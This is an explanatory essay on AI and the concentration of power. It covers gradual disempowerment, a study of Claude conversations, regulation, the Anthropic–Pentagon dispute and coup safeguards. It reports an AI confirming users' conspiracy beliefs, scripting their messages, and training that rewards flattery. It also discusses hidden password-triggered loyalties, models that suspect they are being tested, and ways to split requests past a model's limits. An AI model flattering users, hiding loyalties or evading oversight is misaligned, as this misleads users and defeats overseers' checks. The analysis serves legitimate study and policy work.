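If AI replaced most workers, a government might collect most of its taxes from ten firms instead of millions of people. It would then need an understanding with ten boards rather than most people's willingness to pay, and its finance minister would have much more to fear from the firms than from strikers. A good school would become almost entirely an expense, because its pupils would no longer repay part of its cost through taxes when they grew up. If most citizens lived on government payments, the government could also threaten to cut those payments.

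But the minister's party still has to win elections, and voters who want good schools can vote against a government that closes them. The change matters most when a government is tempted to ignore voters altogether. A government that postponed an election would once have risked strikes and a sharp fall in revenue. In thirty years it could withstand both, so the courts, the army and the election officials would have to stop it without the pressure that strikes and lost revenue once added.

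*AI and the Economy* (2026) predicts, more hopefully, that growth from AI will let governments collect more revenue without raising tax rates, and spend it on schools, health and courts. Governments may well be able to afford this, but one that no longer needed skilled workers might not choose to spend the money this way.

### How far does the comparison with oil go?

A rentier state is a country that lives mainly on income such as oil sales. Its government can tax people lightly, which gives them less reason to take part in politics, and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The paper *Position* (2026) uses the comparison with rentier states to argue that governments should tax the use of AI soon, before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. But the tax would itself give the state an income that does not depend on its citizens, so it could cause the problem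 it is meant to prevent.

How governments use the money therefore matters as much as whether they collect it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical response to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests giving everyone a share of AI taxes to invest, under a law that lets them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that did not depend on each year's budget, as long as later governments kept the law.

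According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), American lawmakers and AI industry leaders are already discussing concrete taxes on AI. The paper says the money could pay for regulators, though a regulator funded by this tax would lose income whenever it held the industry back.

The comparison with oil has several limits. Oil wealth does not always make a government unresponsive, as Norway shows. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway's oil fund and public investment funds in Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that capable states can turn concentrated profits into public wealth. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and many countries would likewise have working elections and courts before they earned much from AI. However, Abu Dhabi shows that a government can save for the public without giving it a vote.

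Oil also stays in the ground, while an AI firm can move its profits abroad through royalties, cloud contracts and the prices its branches charge each other. A country that only buys AI from foreign companies could lose its taxes on wages and get little in return. Its government would then depend on firms it could not properly tax, putting it in a weaker position than most oil states.

The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but an oil state still needs soldiers, nurses and officials, even if it hires many of them from abroad. AI might replace these workers too. Some countries could move directly from oil income to AI income. The Middle East Institute (2026) reports that Gulf governments are investing in AI to move beyond exporting raw resources.

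### How trouble in one system spreads

One might expect the three systems to correct each other, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence can also do harm as it passes between them. In the imagined democracy, it could happen like this:

1. AI-run firms replace most workers and become the main taxpayers.
2. The government supports people who have lost their wages, so they now depend on it.
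3. The firms ask for lighter rules, and the government cannot afford to lose them.
4. People follow the debate about these rules through chatbots and news services that the same firms run.

Gradual loss of control doesn't require a conspiracy, because each firm and minister is only responding to immediate pressures. Fixing the problem in one area can also create it in another. For example, a government that restricts harmful AI-made media gains power over what people read, and if citizens get more direct votes, whoever shapes their opinions gains more power over the state.

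Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes. But the same history also weakens their case, because doctors and campaigners eventually turned public opinion against smoking, and many governments then taxed cigarettes heavily and banned cigarette advertisements. Influence between systems can therefore repair damage as well as spread it, and the paper gives no way to predict which will happen faster.

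### What 1.5 million conversations show

The closest thing to a measurement of gradual loss of control is a study of individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two helped write the paper on gradual disempowerment.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Suppose a town plans to clear a forest. An AI system might distort a resident's beliefs by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub. It might distort her value judgements by pressing her to put jobs above nature when she does not really see it that way. Or it might distort her actions by drafting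 a letter to the council that misstates her position, which she sends without reading closely.

Since a transcript seldom reveals what somebody truly values, the researchers mostly measured potential, meaning whether a conversation could plausibly have this effect. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic published these rates:

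| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Values | The user routinely leaves moral judgements to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

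Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The risk was greatest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development.

The rates are approximate. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so random guesses would be that close 62.5% of the time if every level were equally common.

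In some of the worst cases, Claude told users they were right that a conspiracy was stalking them, using words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote every message for a user in a romance and specified how many hours to wait before sending the next. There were also signs of actual harm, as users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their values in 0.018%. Some sent a message that Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to say so.

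Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answer. In the experiments on political opinions, by contrast, somebody had told the chatbot what to argue for.

### Is it getting worse?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot explain the whole increase.

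A change in who gives ratings, and why, might explain the rise in the share of rated conversations that are potentially disempowering. Suppose that, of 100 rated conversations, five are potentially disempowering and 45 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 20, the same five make up 6.7% of the total instead of 5%. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

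### Why this is not evidence about society

Sharma and colleagues accept that society-wide disempowerment could happen with or without the kind they measured. An accountant, for example, might get honest and accurate advice from AI for years before AI takes over her job and most others. Conversely, a man who regrets sending his partner a message that Claude wrote still has as much say over his government as before.

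People who work with AI may outcompete people who work alone. If they do, and their work expresses values they do not really hold, much of the economy and culture could gradually come to express those values too. Nobody has tested this. Bengio and colleagues call it "highly speculative" that harm to individuals could build up into wider social effects.

The study also lacks a comparison with life without AI. Friends, magazines and fortune-tellers have long told people that their former partners were to blame, and nobody knows whether Claude does so more often. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures of whether people are losing influence over society, such as AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand.

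### Why training can reward flattery

Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted or made judgments against their own values. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave good ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

This matters because developers use people's preferences to train chatbots. Human raters compare pairs of replies, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts their choices. A common formula is

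chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose a flattering reply over an equally good blunt one 55% of the time, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher. A chatbot that learns to always give the higher-scoring reply will flatter every time. Training can therefore turn people's slight preference for flattery into a constant habit in the chatbot, unless developers also reward something else.

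To test whether this happens, Sharma and colleagues created 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used a standard Anthropic preference model to choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the full set. It did not favour such replies as strongly as the thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not filter them out either. Anthropic says that flattery has declined with each generation of its models but has not disappeared.

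Anthropic acknowledges that less flattery would solve only part of the problem, because many users want someone else to decide for them. Flattery can also hurt people outside the conversation. In research cited by Sharma and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that people who had discussed a real conflict with a flattering AI were less willing to make up with the other person.

### Dependence on AI companions

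Some AI companions now have tens of millions of active users. In a survey of 404 regular users, which Bengio and colleagues cite, the most common reasons for using one were fun and curiosity, though some people wanted company. Some studies associate heavy use with more loneliness and less contact with other people, others find that chatbots relieve loneliness, and others find no measurable effect on dependence or social health.

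The associations are hard to interpret because people who are already struggling tend to use AI more. Randomised trials avoid this problem. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of sustained AI use, and neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. These results are a reason to doubt the promises of companies that sell companionship, but they are not evidence that the typical user is harmed.

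Severe dependence affects a small share of users. OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about a million people if ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users. Sharma and colleagues found severe attachment in about one Claude conversation in 1,200. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and romantic relationships were also common. Among conversations that showed at least moderate dependence, about a quarter involved people who had nobody else to turn to or had rejected the help they had, and taking the chatbot away could harm them too.

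### Would people really let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what makes societies change direction. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People in their account mostly look on, but he thinks they would be more likely to organise, strike or revolt. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. The workers threatened by AI today include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

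Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies and public debate. The outcome could therefore vary greatly between countries, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of influence to be global.

If enough people fear that AI is about to take over, they may force governments to restrict it and so prevent the takeover. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in society, caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI.

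This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but it is weaker evidence that people would win. As Jedlička notes, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and a failed revolt may strengthen the existing order. American screenwriters won limits on AI with a strike in 2023, but the strike worked because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that kind of bargaining power fades as AI improves, so resistance would work best early, when the danger is hardest to see. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment.

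### Could owners, voters and regulators reverse course?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes, argues that even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and receive the profits, which they could have AI invest for them. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. The leaders of a few countries and companies could also ask reliable AI where events were heading, and agree to stop. On this view, all people would lose power only if AI were misaligned. Otherwise, a small number of owners and officials would end up with the power. The author guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

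This is little comfort to most people, because few of them own much capital. The objection casts doubt on the claim that everyone would lose control, but ordinary citizens could still lose enough of it to notice.

Kulveit replied in the comments that owners keep their property only while the state protects it, so everything would come to depend on the state. People can also keep formal power after losing actual control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter pointed out that this was hardly gradual, since one English king was executed and another deposed before their successors gave up the rest of their power.

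Voters and regulators could step in earlier if they noticed what was happening. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which governments rush from one visible emergency to the next while people's economic role slowly shrinks. The scenario isn't based on measurements, but politicians do often neglect slow problems. Still, a slow loss of control leaves more time to respond than a coup, and future governments could use better AI to understand it.

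Kulveit and colleagues think competition is the main obstacle. A country that limits AI to keep people in charge may fall behind one that does not, and the more a limit costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the limits slow growth. If a cautious country's economy grows by 3% a year and its rival's by 4%, the rival's economy will grow about 26% relative to the cautious country's in 24 years. If the rival's grows by 6%, its relative size will double in that time. Many countries have kept pensions and minimum wages despite foreign competition, so they might well accept the smaller gap, but the larger one would be much harder to accept, especially if the rival were also a military threat.

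An agreement between rivals would remove some of this pressure, and only a few countries lead in AI. But each would have to check that the others were complying, and might have to let competitors inspect its own training data and code.

People can depend on AI without being disempowered, as long as they can still change their minds. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent, a form of lock-in, only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Regaining it depends partly on skills, which can fade quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became 6% worse at finding tumours unaided within three months of starting to use AI. A hospital can prevent this by having its doctors regularly work without AI, but it has to pay for that practice every year, even when the AI works well.

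## Which rules are meant to prevent these outcomes, and do they fit?

Most existing rules protect individuals from companies. They protect people less well from governments, and hardly any mention the seizure of power. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans a short list of practices and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help police or employers make decisions. The Act also sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

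The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it postpones many of the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 and expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The older bans, including those on manipulation and social scoring, remain.

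### Manipulation

Article 5 of the Act bans manipulative AI, but only under several conditions that must all hold, as the German regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*:

1. Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses techniques that work below conscious awareness, or that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. They become less able to make an informed decision, and make one they would not otherwise have made.
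4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A chatbot that poses as a lover and talks a lonely man out of his savings meets all four conditions. A chatbot with secret instructions to turn voters against a candidate is a harder case. The law firm Freshfields writes that significant harm includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a voter who has changed her mind hasn't suffered any of these. A court might accept that an election won by deception harms a whole group of people, but the wording fits fraud much better than propaganda.

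Proof would also be difficult. In the eight-week experiment with hidden political instructions, the shift in a hypothetical vote was about one percentage point. With a shift that small, nobody can identify which voters would have decided differently without the instructions.

The Act also treats systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so their makers will have to assess risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The July change delayed these duties until December 2027. A company must also make sure people know they are talking to a machine but, as the experiment on chatbot labels found, this doesn't tell them what the machine has been told to achieve.

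Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess "systemic risks", and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how they can do so. The code requires every signatory to examine four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It defines manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, especially over long conversations in which people cannot detect the influence.

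This describes election propaganda much better than the ban does. But it requires developers to assess and reduce a risk, and lets them propose how much risk is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary. A company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion in their safety frameworks, which commit them to testing for certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left the problem to usage rules, such as a ban on political campaigning with its products, and to investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially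 change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

OpenAI's choice has some merit, because influence campaigns struggle more to find an audience than to write persuasively. Watching for networks of fake accounts may therefore achieve more than measuring how persuasive a model is before its release. But it does nothing about the owner of a popular chatbot, which already has the largest audience. OpenAI has also signed the European code, so it has to assess manipulation for the EU whatever its own framework leaves out.

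### Repression

The ban on social scoring is aimed at a state that grades its citizens. According to Freshfields, it applies only if a system evaluates or classifies people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the result leads to worse treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A city that refused people housing because a model had recorded which demonstrations they attended would break the ban on both grounds, but a bank that turned down a borrower who had missed earlier repayments would not.

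The Act also forbids the police to use live face recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. This would rule out the live alerts in Ball's story of a crackdown on protests, but not what Moscow did when it identified protesters from recordings and detained them later. The Act treats such identification as high-risk rather than forbidden, and the duties for that use have not yet begun.

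The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI that a government uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion was probably unavoidable, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, but it is wide. An intelligence service is allowed to use a system that the Act forbids the police to use. If the service lets the police use it too, the Act applies, but it could be enforced only if someone outside found out.

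Each member state also decides how far its regulators may fine public bodies. The Act therefore restrains a government that still obeys its courts, but would do little against one that doesn't. Restraining law-abiding governments is still useful, because a repressive government that comes to power by election inherits whatever surveillance systems its predecessors built.

The Framework Convention on AI is a broader treaty from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. It requires countries to adopt measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers and independent courts. They must also seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely. As written, these provisions cover coups, repression and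 manipulation better than anything in the AI Act.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty does not bind anyone yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified the treaty. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are. The treaty takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, so if all four came in December 2026, it would take effect in April 2027.

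Even then, the treaty would bind countries only loosely, and it provides for no fines. Countries may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them in full, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also need not apply it to national security, although their activities there must still respect international law and democratic institutions.

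### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because these laws mostly don't cover national security, a supplier's own terms can be the strictest limit on what a military does with AI. A dispute in the United States has tested how effective such terms are.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Much surveillance is lawful, including buying location data without a warrant, so "all lawful purposes" could include surveillance that Anthropic ruled out. The Pentagon replied that it could not allow a private company to dictate how it uses its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

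In March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company. Anthropic sued, and the courts have disagreed:

- On 27 August a judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked both orders. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, Lin found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model.
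- On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation.
- The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

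Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won under one law and lost under the other.

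The Pentagon has a real argument, because a company that can decide in a crisis what an army's systems will do is itself one of the dangers in the coup scenarios, and nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. But a limit that the supplier announces before the customer signs differs from a hidden switch, because a government that dislikes the limit can buy from somebody else. Huamani reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Trying to cut Anthropic off from other customers as well goes much further than changing suppliers, and Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

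Other suppliers will have noticed the consequences of refusing. Whatever limits OpenAI's deal contains, the episode suggests that one company's refusal can delay a government but can't stop it if a capable rival is willing to sell. A law against using AI for mass surveillance would bind every supplier, and neither the company nor the Pentagon would decide whether to allow it.

### Loss of control

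The European code comes closest to covering the risk that AI will come to control society. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible sources such as deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that improve other models on their own. Signatories must assess these risks before releasing a model, send the AI Office a report and tell it about serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

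However, these assessments are only as reliable as their tests, and the latest models often suspect that they are being tested. The Act's scope is another weakness. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act currently covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, including the American developers. But a company could keep its strongest model for its own researchers and sell Europeans a weaker one. The stronger model might then fall outside the Act, even though the models that do a company's own research are the ones it is most likely to lose control of first.

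The Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November 2026 after the AI Security Institute's warning, would apply to more countries. The Prime Minister's Office lists four principles:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
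4. AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The proposal has no agreed text. Britain hopes that the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, will sign it at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The United States may not sign. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

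That remark points to a gap in the first principle. It would allow an AI system that did exactly what a dictator wanted, as long as the dictator could correct it at any time. The other three principles would help against a dictator only if the independent experts could publish what they found and the "bad actors" could include a head of government. Independent checks also need staff. ABC News reports that the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

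Rivals find it easier to agree on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the research that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most urgent. They took part as individuals, but some work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. One priority is to find ways of verifying oversight when developers hand it to AI. A companion report lists ten principles for AI agents. For example, an agent should have no more access than its task requires, and people should be able to interrupt it.

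The document is explicitly not a policy. In it, Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but they warn that developers will not adopt the best practices without stronger incentives and somebody to hold them to account. A country can therefore do a good deal about loss of control before any scientific breakthrough by requiring what the more careful developers already do.

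### Coups

The most direct rule against an AI-enabled coup is in the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, published for its model Claude in January 2026. Anthropic uses the document in training to explain how Claude should behave and why. It leaves most decisions to Claude's judgement but sets a few absolute limits. One of them forbids Claude to help any person or group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

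The reasoning, like Forethought's, is that if AI replaces the people who could refuse to help a ruler, Claude should be one of the "many hands" that can still refuse. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether it uses a method widely accepted as fair, such as an election, rather than one that is not, such as fraud. It should also consider whether courts, voters and the press could still hold the winner to account, and whether the bid is being made openly. If Claude finds itself convinced that helping someone gain outsized power would be good, it should take that as a sign that somebody has manipulated it.

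A plotter could get around this in several ways. The constitution covers Anthropic's generally available models but not every specialised model, and an army is likely to want a specialised one. Developers also sometimes keep versions of their models that refuse nothing, to test what the models can do, and anyone who steals or controls such a version can use it without the constitution's limits. A careful plotter could split the work into requests that each look ordinary, such as a staffing plan and a summary of emergency powers. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution at any time.

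Forethought's study on coups, which came out nine months before the constitution, proposes a wider set of safeguards. Developers and governments would write rules that forbid AI to assist with a coup, and include them in model training and sales contracts. Independent auditors would check models for secret loyalties. Several institutions would have access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had sole access. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would direct enough military AI to take over. Forethought also advises governments not to merge AI development into one central project unless this is necessary to reduce some other risk.

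The audits would need deep access to a company. Suppose a secret loyalty appears in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations. An auditor who only talks to the model would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would then have to recognise it. If the loyalty appears only after somebody enters a long password, no realistic number of conversations will reveal it. Forethought therefore wants auditors to examine the training data and code as well. Neither the AI Act nor the Council of Europe's treaty requires an audit for secret loyalties.

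Buying from several suppliers is more complicated than it seems. Suppose, again for illustration, that an army divides its systems equally among three suppliers, each with an independent 10% chance of having been corrupted.

| What the plotters need | Chance with one supplier | Chance with three suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Control of at least two-thirds of the systems | 10% | 2.8% |
| Control of any one supplier's systems | 10% | 27.1% |

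If a third of the army's systems is enough for a coup, having three suppliers nearly triples the danger, because the plotters have three chances to corrupt a supplier. That is a serious possibility, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough. The rule works only if the other two-thirds would resist, so systems from different suppliers must not share a commander, a network or a software update that could disable them all.

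Sharing access also creates a security risk. A parliament or a court with the best AI could check how the executive uses its own copy. But every additional user is another account that hackers can break into, and the systems most useful for a coup are also the most useful for cyberattacks. It makes more sense to give full access to a handful of institutions that distrust each other than to release everything to the public.

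Most of these measures would also help against loss of control. An auditor who checks whether a model is loyal to its maker may find that it has aims of its own, and limits on how many weapons one person can command apply equally well to one AI system. Governments that doubt either danger, that people will use AI to take control or that AI will take control itself, still have a reason to pay for the audits because of the other.

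### Gradual disempowerment

No rule limits how much of the economy or the state AI may run. The closest is the AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee and override high-risk systems, which will start to apply to decisions on jobs, credit and benefits in December 2027. This requirement protects applicants one at a time, and an official may formally meet it while the system makes the decisions. An official who signs off on 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each.

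| Scenario | Main rule | Who enforces it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI Act ban; European code of practice | National regulators for the ban, the AI Office for the Act's duties on models | The ban largely misses political influence that does no clear harm to a person |
| Repression | AI Act bans on social scoring and live face recognition | National regulators and courts | Military and national security uses |
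| Repression and coups | Council of Europe convention | Nobody until it takes effect, then mainly the countries themselves | National defence |
| Loss of control | European code of practice | The AI Office, through the Act | Possibly models that companies keep for internal use |
| Loss of control | Manchester Compact | Nobody, as it is only a proposal | Obedient AI in the hands of a dictator |
| Coups | Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Other developers and some specialised models |
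| Gradual disempowerment | AI Act duty of human oversight | National regulators, from December 2027 | The combined effect of many separate decisions |

A rule for the last row would be hard to write, because each use of AI in a tax office or a bank may be reasonable by itself, and a cap on the total would be arbitrary. Governments could at least require public offices to show every few years that they can still do their most important work without a given AI system. Such tests are already familiar for power cuts.

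### Could the rules themselves concentrate power?

Anyone strong enough to prevent these outcomes might also be strong enough to cause one. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when very strong governance would be needed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been useful or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that destroys civilisation by default. He argues that if anybody could make a nuclear bomb at home from simple materials, for example, the world would need policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can stop any state.

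The policing would have to be close to perfect. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, the world would have about 8,000 such people. For a 90% chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which AI and human officers monitor. He does not recommend this outright, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant take and keep power.

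The argument assumes that anyone could create the danger, but few can currently afford to train the most advanced AI. Inspectors could therefore monitor a limited number of sites and companies instead of the whole population. This reply weakens as AI capabilities spread. Casper and Mindermann estimate that the models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones, and nobody can recall a downloadable model after its release.

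Even so, total surveillance is a bad choice, because it would certainly create the tools for the repression scenario in order to prevent a disaster that may never become possible. Making attacks fail can provide much of the protection instead. Casper and Mindermann recommend two measures that don't require monitoring everyone: faster repair of software weaknesses and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which somebody could use to make a pathogen.

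The United Nations faces a milder version of the charge. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) points out that the UN's scientific panel warns about a few firms' control of AI while supporting AI's rapid spread to poorer countries, even though that spread depends on the same firms' investment. A country's own companies may build a data centre there and still fill it with Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud software and OpenAI's models. The panel favours a Global AI Fund to help countries catch up. McNeil argues that if technology companies supply much of the fund's money, computing power and expertise, it will deepen the dependence it was meant to remedy.

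This argument is persuasive about the fund but less so about what to do instead. Countries that stayed away from AI would not reduce anybody's share of the world's computing power, and they would have even less say over the technology. McNeil accepts that the UN cannot force companies or countries to give up control of their computing power. But a fund can attach conditions to its money. It could prefer models that a country can run on its own machines, and pay for local engineers who could move a hospital or a ministry from one supplier to another. A country that can afford to switch suppliers is much less dependent, even if all the suppliers are foreign.

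The risk is most direct with safeguards against coups, because somebody has to run them. A president who believes an AI company might seize power can send trusted allies to supervise it. Even if the president is sincere, the company then answers to those allies, which makes it easier for the president to stage a coup. Someone who fears a rival's coup can also talk himself into acting first, much as Reeves did in the story of Project Prometheus.

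Forethought argues that even powerful people should want strong protections, because each of them is more likely to lose a struggle for total power than to win it. With ten serious contenders, the average one has a 10% chance of ending up in charge and a 90% chance of living under somebody else. Most generals, ministers and chief executives should find this convincing. A sitting president, whose consent matters most, is less likely to be convinced because he may put his own chances much higher.

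Safeguards are safer if they do not depend on a leader's good intentions. Parliament, the courts and the opposition could each appoint some of the auditors for fixed terms, and any auditor could be allowed to publish a warning without the others' permission. The auditors could be allowed to inspect a company's models but not to give the models orders. A leader could still abolish such a body, but he would have to do so publicly, before the systems it monitored could be of much use to him.

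Anthropic's case shows how much this separation matters. The department that wanted fewer limits on Claude also decided whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, and only judges, whom the department had not appointed, could overrule it.

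## How do these fears compare with harms AI already causes?

AI already harms people through fraud, sexual deepfakes, discrimination and wrongful automated decisions. Some critics want governments to deal with these harms before worrying about coups or machines that take control. There is far more evidence for the present harms, but the statistics are incomplete, and the best-known one dates from 2019.

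### Fraud

Criminals use AI to clone voices, forge documents and invent people. The FBI first counted such cases separately in its 2025 figures, which list 22,364 complaints related to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The bureau now receives almost 3,000 complaints of online crime a day, according to its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). About 60 of these concerned AI.

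Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to all online crime that year, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The AI cases made up about 4% of those losses. The average AI complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But investment scams, which are expensive for victims with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the AI losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

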